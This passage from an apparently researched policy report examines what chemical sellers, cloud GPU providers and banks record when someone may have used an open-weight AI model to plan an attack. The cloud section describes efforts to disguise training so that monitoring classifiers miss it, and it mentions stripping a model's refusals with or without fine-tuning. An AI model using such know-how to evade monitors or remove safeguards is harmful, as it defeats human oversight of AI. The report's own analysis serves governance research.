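Great Britain regulates these sales under the Poisons Act 1972, in a system that resembles the European one. Private buyers need a Home Office licence for the most sensitive substances, and the seller checks the licence against photo ID and records the sale on it. Buyers need no licence for a second group of chemicals, but sellers must report suspicious purchases. Since the latest major changes to the Act took effect in October 2023, sellers must make these reports within 24 hours, check business customers and keep their details for 18 months. Online marketplaces now have duties too.

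The British Act covers listed poisons as well as explosives precursors, whereas the EU regulation covers only explosives precursors. If somebody used a model's advice to plan a poisoning, a British seller of a listed poison would be legally required to report a suspicious purchase. In the EU, any such duty would have to come from another law.

### The American patchwork

The United States has no single law of this kind. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), the programme that came closest to a national system, dealt mainly with sites that held dangerous chemicals and aimed to stop terrorists from attacking them or stealing from them.

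GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report from Congress's auditing office, describes how the programme worked. Of roughly 45,000 facilities that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had classed about 3,200 as high-risk, mostly because of the quantities and concentrations they held. These facilities had to write security plans, accept inspections and check their staff. When the programme ended, CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist. These were employees and visitors with unescorted access to restricted areas, not customers. Buying a chemical from one of these facilities would therefore probably not have brought Dale to CISA's attention, although applying for a job there would have.

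The programme ended because Congress let its legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate (Axios, 2023). CISA could then no longer inspect facilities under the programme or make them report their chemicals of interest, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Statutes*. Congress had not restored the authority when GAO published its report more than three years later. CISA still offers some voluntary help, but the number of active staff working on chemical security fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in 2025.

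Some of the evidence has also become hard to use. When GAO asked to see the data CISA had collected before the programme ended, it learned that the agency no longer kept them in a readily accessible form. Chokepoint records can serve as evidence only if someone keeps paying to maintain the archive.

Drug precursors have a separate system. Companies that handle chemicals on the Drug Enforcement Administration's lists must report transactions that involve an extraordinary quantity, an unusual method of payment or delivery, or anything else that suggests someone will use the chemical to make illegal drugs. They report by phone as soon as practicable, follow up in writing within 15 days, and keep transaction records for two years. Pharmacies also keep a logbook for certain cold medicines, which buyers sign after showing photo ID. These sales are better documented than most sales of explosives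 precursors.

For other suspicious chemical purchases, the government relies heavily on voluntary tips. The FBI encourages suppliers to call if an order worries them, and its field offices have staff who deal with chemical threats. A company that doesn't report usually breaks no law, but one advantage over a list is that suppliers can report any product that seems suspicious.

### The Aldawsari case

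The best-known success of supplier reporting began on 1 February 2011, when Carolina Biological Supply, a chemical supplier in North Carolina, contacted the FBI. Khalid Aldawsari, a 20-year-old Saudi student in Lubbock, Texas, had tried to buy a toxic chemical that also has ordinary uses. According to the FBI's affidavit, he wanted the order sent to a freight company that would hold it for him.

The freight company, Con-way Freight, became suspicious too, because the order did not appear to be for commercial use. It sent the package back to the supplier and told the police. Aldawsari falsely claimed to be connected with a university and told the supplier he wanted the chemical for his own off-campus research. The supplier kept asking questions, and he cancelled the order and tried another supplier.

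The FBI put him under surveillance and twice searched his flat in secret. Agents found chemicals, laboratory glassware, wiring and a journal in which he had written about planning an attack. His emails, which he often sent to himself, included notes on explosives and a list of possible targets that included the Dallas home of former President George W. Bush. Agents arrested him on 23 February, 22 days after the supplier's tip. A jury convicted him in June 2012 of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, and that November a judge sentenced him to life in prison.

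Neither company could have known all this from one order. They noticed that a private individual wanted an industrial product, that the delivery arrangement was odd and, later, that his explanation was easy to check. Their tips gave the FBI a reason to look at him, but most of the evidence of his intent came from his own writing.

Aldawsari had also bought two other chemicals for the plan in December 2010, but investigators appear to have learned of these sales only after the February tip. If he had asked an open-weight model for help on his own laptop, Carolina Biological Supply would have made the same call for the same reasons, and only a search of the laptop might have revealed that he had used the model.

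### How many suspicious purchases do staff report?

Aldawsari's case is well known because someone reported it. A suspicious sale that nobody reports may be discovered only after an attack, or never. Successful tips therefore can't show how often staff miss warning signs.

Since 2022, EU countries have had to send the European Commission yearly counts of reported suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts, with online and offline trade counted separately. The Commission's public page on the law lists national rules and contact points but not these counts. The counts would be of limited use even if they were public, because countries don't have to include how many reports led to an investigation or an arrest, which chemicals the buyers wanted, or whether AI was involved.

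An official evaluation might supply some of this. The regulation required the European Commission to present one by 2 February 2026, but in September 2026 the Commission's web page, dated November 2025, still described the work as under way. In *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), part of its internal security strategy, the Commission also promised a proposal during 2026 to revise the regulation.

The European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026), a counter-terrorism plan published in February, stated that access to the means of attack "needs to be further restricted". It also warned that people are abusing generative AI to write instruction manuals for attacks, but it didn't distinguish open models from hosted ones or link the warning to any count of suspicious purchases.

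Comparing the number of reports between countries requires care. Under the EU's separate rules on drug precursors, the number of suspicious transactions that companies report has varied widely between countries, as have staffing, inspections and penalties. A country may have many reports because it has many criminals, or because it has more inspectors who visit shops and explain the rules.

National laws also develop at different speeds. Novinata.bg's *Затягат контрола върху вещества за производство на експлозиви заради заплахата от тероризъм*, a Bulgarian news report, describes a government bill that would designate a contact point for reports and penalise companies that fail to report. If reports rose after such a law took effect, the increase would mainly reflect more companies reporting.

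A better way to measure what staff miss is a test purchase, in which inspectors send someone to a shop to behave suspiciously and see what happens. The inspectors know how many attempts they made, which a contact point can't know about real criminals. Suppose they make 100 test purchases, each with at least one warning sign. Staff notice something odd in 40 cases and report 10 of those. Then

P(report) = P(staff notice) × P(staff report | they notice) = 0.4 × 0.25 = 10 percent

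The contact point would record 10 reports, and without the test nobody would know about the other 90. Failing to notice and failing to report also call for different remedies. Training might help staff notice more, but a clerk who noticed and said nothing may have feared losing a customer or accusing an innocent person.

These numbers are invented, and authorities seldom publish test results that could replace them. A test also measures only how staff react to the signs the testers chose to show. Without such results, a low number of reports could mean that few people are trying to buy bomb precursors or that few shops are paying attention. The share of reports that lead to an investigation is just as uncertain, although each contact point could in principle calculate it from its own files.

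### Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, has a more thorough system for tracking toxic chemicals. It sorts the most worrying ones into three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry needs them. Every year governments declare which sites produced, processed or consumed scheduled chemicals above certain amounts, and how much the country imported and exported. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors to check the declarations. In the United States, companies submit their declarations to the Commerce Department.

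This works well for the treaty's original concern, which was whether a state was making chemical weapons under cover of ordinary industry. An inspector can compare a factory's equipment and accounts with its government's declarations. But the declarations cover facilities and national totals, so a single bottle bought from a distributor is at most a tiny part of a yearly total, and its buyer ordinarily doesn't appear.

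Export controls record more about individual customers. For some sales to countries outside the treaty, the exporter must get a certificate naming the end user and the chemical's intended use. Customs services also share information about precursor shipments through Programme Global Shield. Either source might help expose a front company buying for a weapons programme, but neither would be much help in identifying someone who buys from a local shop.

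### Why chemicals give a weaker signal than DNA

Most DNA customers never order a sequence of concern, so when a company's software finds one, it leaves few customers to investigate. The same kind of check helps very little with chemicals. If a chain of hardware shops made 100,000 sales a year of products that contain reportable precursors, a program that flagged every listed chemical would produce 100,000 alerts, nearly all about people stripping paint or fertilizing their lawns. The useful information is how the customer behaves, which a busy clerk has to notice and write down.

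Chemicals also have far more sellers than gene-length DNA, which about 200 companies make by IFP's count. GAO's figure of 45,000 chemical facilities covers only the United States, and only sites that handle hazardous chemicals, not every shop that sells a household product containing one. Training the staff of 200 companies is manageable, but hardware shops, garden centres, pharmacies and websites will always have some new staff who haven't been trained yet.

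Chemical suppliers often have few records to search. A DNA company needs a delivery address, but a shopper can buy a small amount of a reportable chemical with cash, which may leave only a till entry showing the product and time. The EU regulation treats large amounts of cash as a warning sign, but small cash purchases are normal. Some people already have the chemical left over from a job years ago and don't need to buy it.

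Trying to buy a restricted chemical is a stronger signal than buying a reportable one, because the law has already excluded many innocent buyers. In a country with a ban, a private person who tries to buy one is doing something unusual, though perhaps only because they hadn't heard of the rule. The signal is strongest when several facts are suspicious, as when Aldawsari ordered an industrial product as a private individual and falsely claimed a university connection.

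AI advice could make suspicious customers harder for staff to notice. Two of the EU's five warning signs depend on customers not knowing what the chemical is normally for. A customer who has discussed a product with a capable model, or read about it in a textbook, may sound less ignorant in the shop. If more people planned attacks with such help, attempts could rise while staff noticed a smaller share of them, and the number of reports might hardly change.

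## What do cloud GPU providers know about who runs a model?

If a model coached Dale before he went to the shop, he may have run it on a computer rented from a cloud provider. The provider would know a lot about the rental but usually very little about the model, even though it is the only one of the four companies whose machines run the model.

### What one rental leaves behind

To rent GPUs, a customer opens an account, picks a type of machine, pays by the hour and controls the machine remotely. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help regulate AI, lists the information these companies hold, based on their privacy policies and conversations with them.

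| Kind of record | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses (which identify an internet connection), times of access | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of machines, hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Group of linked machines | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by making the job less efficient |
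| Single machine | How busy the GPU and its memory are | Some providers | Partly, by making the job less efficient |
| Content | Code, data, training settings | Normally not | Does not arise |

Providers may also hold phone numbers, tax numbers and copies of identity documents. They collect all this to send bills, fix faults and catch fraud. How long they keep it depends on their own needs and the regulations that apply to them.

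The last column shows a problem for investigators, because the records that could identify Dale are the easiest to falsify and the ones he can't alter describe only the machine. The provider might be certain that somebody used eight GPUs for ten hours on a Tuesday but have a false name for the customer.

Cloud GPU providers deliberately avoid access to what customers keep on rented machines, because a hospital or law firm would be unlikely to rent a machine if the provider could read its files. As a result, when a customer copies an open-weight model onto rented GPUs, the provider's ordinary records don't include the model's name, and anyone trying to identify it has to rely on indirect traces.

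### Renting a machine or renting a model

Dale could also have used the same open-weight model as a hosted service. In hosted inference, a company such as Together AI or Fireworks runs the model on its own servers, and customers send it prompts. The company knows which model it is running, and every prompt and reply passes through its systems. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads training examples and the company trains the model on them, so it handles both the examples and the altered model. If Dale wanted a model that never refused, the examples he uploaded might make that obvious.

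A company that handles prompts doesn't necessarily read them. It may have promised its customers confidentiality, and in the United States the Stored Communications Act limits when it may give their content to the government. As a compromise for hosted services, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that software scan for particular kinds of misuse, such as pathogen development, and keep logs for inspection only when a very precise filter finds signs of such misuse.

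Cloud providers might not be able to read what customers do on rented bare machines until confidential computing advances. This technology processes data in a sealed part of the chip that even the machine's owner can't read. It might let a customer prove some fact about a job, such as which kind of data it used, without revealing the rest. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Their doubt seems reasonable, although several of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud computing and would bear some of the cost.

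The same questions to the same model can therefore leave very different evidence. A provider that hosts inference could have a file on Dale like the ones Anthropic had on its five groups of scientists, while a provider that rents out a bare machine has an invoice and some power readings.

### Telling training from inference

A provider that can't read a job may still be able to work out what kind of job it is. This is called workload classification, and it works because different jobs use the hardware differently. Inference only passes data forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. These extra steps affect how much power the GPU draws and how it uses its memory.

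*Governing Through the Cloud* cites encouraging early results in which classifiers told apart AI jobs of ten designs with 95 percent accuracy, using data on more than 3,000 jobs. It explains that real customers' jobs would be harder to classify, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of machine and with more uniform software than a provider would see. An error rate of 5 percent could also be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

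In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the largest data-centre chips. They recorded nine different measurements every second, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which showed the code or data. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. It identified 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly labelled 3.06 percent of the other runs as training.

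They then tried to fool the classifier with 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining it as they went. On families it had not trained on, its accuracy averaged 92.2 percent, but it detected fewer than 90 percent of the runs in five families, and its accuracy on the hardest ones fell to between 43 and 87 percent. It also did much worse when trained on home GPUs and tested on data-centre ones.

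*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses a sensor clipped to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, because a dishonest operator could fake the GPU's own readings. Using 930 five-second recordings of power draw alone, the study distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. It also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of them, a classifier hardened against such tricks caught at least 99 percent of the disguised runs. The method would suit a treaty inspector who doesn't trust the data centre better than police investigating misuse of an open model, who would usually have the provider's cooperation.

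Neither accuracy figure shows how often an alert would be right in daily use, because that depends on the share of jobs that are training. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, about 62 percent of the runs were training. If, hypothetically, only 1,000 of a provider's 100,000 jobs were training, the classifier would catch 989 of them at the study's rates and raise about 3,030 false alerts on the other 99,000. Only about one alert in four would then be about training. Even a correct alert would show only that a customer had trained something, as the doctoral student did when she fine-tuned her model.

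Small jobs are harder still to detect from outside the building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) asks whether someone watching a single electricity meter could tell that a data centre was running one big training job. It treats the power used for AI at any moment as a sum:

total power = main training run + smaller training runs + fine-tuning jobs

To test a detector, the researchers compare this with a data centre where inference has replaced the main run and the other two terms stay the same. Both cases include fine-tuning jobs as noise that the detector has to ignore, and Dale's job would be a tiny part of that noise.

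### How small a fine-tuning job is

Rules on AI computing have mostly dealt with scale. Executive Order 14110 made developers report any training run that used more than 10^26 operations, an operation being a single calculation such as one multiplication. A provider can estimate the total from its billing records:

operations = number of GPUs × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the GPU's top speed that the job achieves. Suppose Dale fine-tunes a model for 10 hours, or 36,000 seconds, on eight GPUs that can each do about 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 30 percent of that speed:

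8 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 36,000 ≈ 9 × 10^19

This is less than a millionth of the threshold. Even if he kept all eight GPUs busy for the whole week of his rental, they would do about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, or about 1/70,000 of the threshold.

The gap is so large because Dale doesn't have to build the model. The developer has already done the enormous computation needed to train it, and Dale can download it for free. A threshold for training runs applies to the developer's work, and later work on the model uses so little computation that it hardly counts toward the threshold.

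*Governing Through the Cloud* deliberately leaves out small customers. It focuses on companies able to build or deploy frontier models, so it reasonably recommends filtering by scale first and ignoring the vast majority of jobs. If a government lowered the threshold enough to include Dale, it would also include the student, start-ups, university departments and hobbyists, and the provider would still have to work out which of them was dangerous.

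### American rules on knowing the customer

The American effort to make cloud companies identify their customers began as a response to hacking. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to write rules for checking the foreign customers of American companies that rent out servers. The department published its proposal in January 2024. According to *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, providers and their foreign resellers would have to run customer identification programmes and collect know-your-customer information. The department could also restrict access for foreign actors who used the services maliciously.

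By then the proposal was also meant to implement part of Executive Order 14110, which had added AI training to the concerns. The duty to report large training runs ended when Trump revoked that order. The 2021 order was separate, but the proposed rule seems never to have become final. In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues still described cloud KYC as a proposal.

Even a final rule would have given investigators little information about Dale if he were American. To identify foreign customers, a provider would presumably have to ask all its customers where they were from, so it might have a record of Dale's answer and how it checked that answer.

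*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that providers keep much fuller customer records. Providers would ask what the computing power was for, notice when usage didn't fit the answer, share information with other providers to catch people evading the checks, and record which customers they turned away. These records would be as useful to an investigator as a DNA company's correspondence with a customer, but the scheme covered only customers above a high threshold of computing power.

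After 2024, most of the activity moved to export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. American rules barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not itself an export (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Chinese companies could therefore rent the same chips in other countries, and data centres multiplied in Malaysia and its neighbours (National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)).

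In its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, the Biden administration told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if they were helping to train certain powerful models for customers headquartered in particular countries. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but some older controls remained. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes later guidance confirming that companies headquartered in China still needed a licence to receive advanced chips, even at sites outside China.

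The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over access through the cloud. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026)). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* lists three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach to the annual defence package, and this act is not among them.

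Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an interim rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

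The amount equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)), so Dale's eight would be about 1 percent of it. The rule will still produce new customer records. BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep information about the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers, including who owns or controls them, and treats a data centre's refusal to provide it as a warning sign (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). These records could reveal that a Chinese company is renting through a subsidiary. But they cover ownership, and nobody has to ask private customers what they plan to do with the GPUs.

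The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would create something closer to the suspicious-purchase reports that chemical sellers make. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department (IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026)). Its sponsors presented it as a measure against China and other adversaries. If the final wording covered misuse in general, a provider could report suspicions about Dale, but it would first need some reason to be suspicious.

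### Europe and China

Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom seems to have a customer identification rule written for GPU rental. The EU's Digital Services Act does require hosting companies, including cloud services, to alert the authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A company offering hosted inference might find such information in a customer's prompts, but one that rents out bare machines rarely will.

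China's Cybersecurity Law has stricter identity rules. Network operators must make users of many online services register under their real names and keep network logs for at least six months. These records could help Chinese police find the person behind an account, but the law is not meant to reveal which model a customer ran.

### Privacy, cost and the replies

Supporters of know-your-customer (KYC) checks by cloud providers usually cite banking as a precedent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls these checks a natural extension of what banks already do. It proposes that large providers log all access and usage under verified identities, open their records to regulators and refuse large amounts of computing power to unverified customers.

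Goemans and colleagues cite a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, for the objection that this would conflict with privacy law. *Governing Through the Cloud* responds that the checks would only need to apply to a small number of large corporate customers. European data protection law protects individuals much more strictly than companies. Regulators could also receive only general usage figures, while the provider kept the detailed records confidential unless an enforcement case required them.

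This is a good defence of checks on companies that train frontier models, but it doesn't justify searching for someone like Dale. He is an individual renting a few machines, the kind of customer the paper promises to leave alone. A government that wanted records of small rentals would have to justify collecting data on many private people, nearly all of them harmless, and it could not use this argument to do so.

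The burden of monitoring depends on what the provider collects. Rahman and Tajdari take readings from counters built into Nvidia's chips, which doesn't measurably slow the customer's job. An earlier method that used a more detailed profiling tool increased running time by 1,200 to 5,300 percent. Identity checks take staff time, as they do for DNA companies. Reading customers' content is the most expensive option and raises the hardest legal questions.

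Monitoring may also not reveal much. A provider could look for unusually heavy inference, which might work for dangerous tasks that need a lot of computing power, such as searching large amounts of code for security flaws. Goemans and colleagues aren't sure that even this would stand out from other customers' heavy use. Asking a model for advice about a chemical takes far less computing power, and might look the same as getting help with an essay.

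They think the methods would work best together. If a content filter flagged a customer whose usage had also suddenly jumped, the provider would have better grounds to inspect particular logs, unless the customer was verified and had a legitimate reason for both. But this requires a content filter, so it would only work for hosted services.

### Models that run at home

All of this assumes that the person uses somebody else's computer. Whether they need to depends largely on the size of the model, because its weights have to fit in the GPU's memory:

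memory needed = number of weights × bytes per weight

People who package models for home use often store each weight less precisely, in about half a byte, at some cost in quality. A model with 8 billion weights then takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on the laptop GPU in Rahman and Tajdari's test, with its 6 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes. No ordinary home computer has a GPU with that much memory, but eight rented H200s have more than 1,100 gigabytes between them. (Running a model takes some extra memory on top of this.)

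So a requirement on cloud providers would mostly affect people who want the largest models. It may still be worthwhile, since Tse and colleagues expect the main danger from frontier open models to come from actors with substantial resources. But a small model can make up for some of its weakness by doing more computation on each question, according to Goemans and colleagues. They cite a technique that brought a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 4 billion weights level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Someone might therefore get a better answer from a small model by letting a laptop run overnight.

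He wouldn't need to fine-tune the model himself either. He could download one of the many models whose refusals someone has already removed. He could also remove them without any training, which *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes as the easiest route for people with few resources. The training job that a cloud provider's classifier is meant to detect may therefore never happen.

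Nobody seems to have measured how much open-model use takes place on private computers. Download counts don't show whether a model is used every day or was never opened. Proposals for monitoring AI hardware generally leave out home equipment, as Rahman and Tajdari point out, and a model can run on a laptop without an internet connection once downloaded. If a suspect has no cloud account, an investigator can't tell whether they ran a model at home or never used one.

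## What do banks and payment processors see?

Dale's bank has records of his payments for all three purchases, and it has proof of his identity because it checked this when he opened the account. It also has years of his earlier spending to compare with that week's.

### What a payment record contains

When a seller charges a card, the bank learns the card number, the seller's name and location, the amount, the date and time, and a four-digit merchant category code for the seller's line of business. It rarely learns what the customer bought. Dale's statement would show a payment to a DNA company, but the payment could look the same whether he ordered a gene from a dangerous virus or a harmless gene. If he bought the chemical through an online marketplace, the statement might name only the marketplace.

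Payment records for some purchasing cards issued by universities, companies and government offices can include a description of each item, if the seller chooses to send it. The doctoral student's university card might therefore leave a fuller record than Dale's personal one.

A subscription to a hosted model would appear on a card statement under the seller's name. An open-weight model usually costs nothing to download, so the bank has no payment to record. Card records are therefore better evidence of the use of paid, hosted models than of open ones.

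The bank's wide view also depends on Dale using one account. TechRadar's *US Treasury wants banks to be better at filing cyber scam reports* gives an example from cryptocurrency fraud. A brokerage sees a customer cash in a retirement account, a bank sees a transfer to a crypto exchange, and the exchange sees the customer buy digital coins and send them away, but none of the three can tell what happened overall. If Dale had used three cards from three banks, each bank would know about only one ordinary purchase.

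### The gun shop code

Narrower merchant categories can make payment records more informative. The United States has long argued over whether to create one for gun shops, which used to share codes with sporting goods shops and miscellaneous retailers. In September 2022 the International Organization for Standardization, which maintains the codes, approved a separate one at the request of Amalgamated Bank in New York.

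Supporters hoped that banks could use the code to notice unusual buying before a mass shooting. They often cited Omar Mateen, who killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016. Andrew Ross Sorkin reported in the *New York Times* in 2018 that Mateen had put more than $26,000 on credit cards in the 12 days before the attack and searched online for reasons banks stop purchases.

Opponents saw the code as a way to monitor lawful gun buyers. They also pointed out that it identifies the shop, not the goods, so a rifle and a gun safe would look the same. Visa, Mastercard and American Express agreed to adopt the code but paused in March 2023, as Republican-led states moved to prohibit it. California then required that gun shops be assigned the code by May 2025, while Florida and Texas restricted its use. How much a bank can learn about a gun purchase therefore depends partly on the state where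 the shop is.

A similar merchant code for DNA synthesis would add little, because a bank could search for payments to known DNA companies. Chemical purchases are harder to identify. Chemical wholesalers already have their own code, but a hardware shop that sells acetone has the same code as one that sells only hammers.

### From alert to suspicious activity report

Banks must already look for signs of crime in their customers' payments. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank that suspects a crime must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department.

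Software usually starts the process by comparing transactions with a set of rules and with the customer's own habits. A run of cash deposits just under $10,000 is a classic trigger for an alert, because banks must report cash transactions above that amount. An analyst then looks at the account and closes most alerts at this stage, for example because the customer had sold a car. If the analyst can't explain the activity, an investigator gathers the account's history, looks for connected people and writes up what happened.

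Compliance staff decide whether to file a suspicious activity report. Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* says that regulators expect people to make this decision, even when software helps draft the report, and that backlogs sometimes make reports late. A bank generally has 30 days to file after detecting the suspicious facts, or 60 if it has no suspect. It must keep the report and its supporting documents for five years, and it may not tell the customer about the report.

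Dale's week might not get as far as an alert. Banks must report suspicious transactions that total at least $5,000, though they may report smaller ones. Suppose his eight GPUs cost $3 an hour each and he rented them for the whole week, while the gene cost $210 and the chemical $40:

8 × 168 hours × $3 + $210 + $40 = $4,282

The rental price is invented, but the total would be below the threshold even if Dale rented far more computing than he needs for fine-tuning. The larger obstacle is that the system is mainly meant to detect criminal proceeds. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* describes launderers as trying to hide such proceeds among trillions of dollars of legitimate transactions. Dale is spending his wages, and only his plans for the goods are criminal.

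Payment processors, which connect shops to the card networks, know more about the seller. A processor typically checks what a business sells before taking it on as a customer, then watches for refunds and complaints. But many processors that only settle merchants' sales fall outside the federal definition of a money transmitter, so they don't have to file suspicious activity reports (SARs).

Banks already report suspected crimes that depend on buying chemicals, such as fentanyl trafficking. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN issues analysis of fentanyl-related BSA reports* (2025) counts 1,246 reports that identified suspected fentanyl activity in 2024, involving about $1.4 billion. That total includes all kinds of fentanyl transactions, so purchases of precursor chemicals can be only part of it. A fentanyl network also buys chemicals repeatedly and has to move its earnings, so banks have far more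 to notice than they would with one order from Dale.

### How many reports, and how many help?

Financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal 2025, which ended that September, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They filed 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), an accounting firm's summary of FinCEN data, gives 4.1 million for calendar 2025. The most likely reason for the gap is that the public statistics omit reports that continue or amend earlier ones. Thomson Reuters estimates that including them would add about 20 percent.

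Banks have good reason to file a report when in doubt, because an unnecessary report takes some staff time, while a missing one can contribute to a large fine. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025. Bank of America later received a $1.2 billion penalty, which *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, treats as a warning against relying too heavily on automated monitoring.

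The best-known estimate of how many reports help comes from the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks. It surveyed 19 institutions about 2017 and published the results in 2018. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough idea of the whole process:

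0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

That is about 16 inquiries for every 10,000 alerts. The figure is old, and it comes from an industry that wants to file fewer reports. It also leaves out cases where an investigator reads a SAR, or finds a name in one, without contacting the bank.

FinCEN's figures are much more favourable. Users searched FinCEN's data more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. Only 2.5 million searches went through its own search tool. The rest came from agencies that have built the data into their systems, so many of those were probably automatic. In a survey of about 1,400 users of the search tool, 90 percent said the data helped them identify new leads. FinCEN warns that the response rate was low, and people who never found the data useful may have been less likely to reply, or to use the tool at all.

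The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators report that 88.6 percent of the cases they opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing about the main subject, but only 11.7 percent began with such a filing. Nearly nine in ten of the cases that began with a filing began with a suspicious activity report (SAR). So filings more often add information to an investigation than start one, even in tax and money cases, where bank data should be most useful.

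The FBI's figures, which FinCEN also published, show how this varies by type of crime. The last column includes reports of large cash transactions as well as SARs.

| FBI programme, fiscal 2025 | Subjects named in SARs | SARs naming them | Active investigations linked to SARs or cash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex financial crime | 5,257 | 14,167 | 38.8% |
| Organised drug crime | 1,353 | 2,173 | 47.6% |
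| Public corruption | 848 | 1,990 | 27.4% |
| Organised crime groups designated as terrorists | 581 | 1,166 | 32.8% |
| International terrorism | 279 | 636 | 15.1% |

International terrorism is probably the closest of these to what Dale is planning, and it has the weakest connection to bank reports. Its 636 SARs were about one in 7,500 of all those filed that year. Most of the others concerned different crimes, so they weren't necessarily wrong, but an analyst looking for a future attacker in SARs would have to read a great many reports about fraud first.

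### A tag for deepfakes

On 13 November 2024, FinCEN (2024) warned about fraud that uses deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. It asked any institution that suspected such fraud to write "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in a set field of the suspicious activity report (SAR) and again in the narrative. Chokepoint records rarely have a specific way to indicate AI use.

Reports describing suspected deepfakes increased in 2023 and 2024. Criminals were using generative AI to make or alter identity documents, and some used these documents to open accounts for receiving and laundering stolen money. Banks often discovered this when they rechecked a customer's documents. For instance, an online search might show that the customer's photograph came from a public gallery of AI-generated faces. Other warning signs include identity documents that contradict one another and repeated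 technical trouble during a live video check.

The warning also mentions that some AI tools are open-source, so users can modify them and possibly get round their controls. But the key term covers every kind of AI tool and doesn't record which model was used. A bank that spots a fake passport picture would seldom know which model produced it.

FinCEN doesn't seem to have published the number of reports that carry the tag. In June 2026, *Financial Trend Analyses*, its list of published studies of such reports, covered subjects from ransomware to wildlife trafficking but not deepfakes. The tag was still in use, since FinCEN's *Dating or Defrauding* (2026), a notice on romance scams, referred banks to the 2024 warning for filing instructions.

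FinCEN could presumably get the number with a simple search, because it has counted reports with other key terms this way. A key term from 2023 helped it find 33,904 reports of suspected cryptocurrency investment scams, filed between September 2023 and the end of 2025. Another helped it find 67,540 reports possibly related to human smuggling over three years, according to Mondaq's *Following The Money*.

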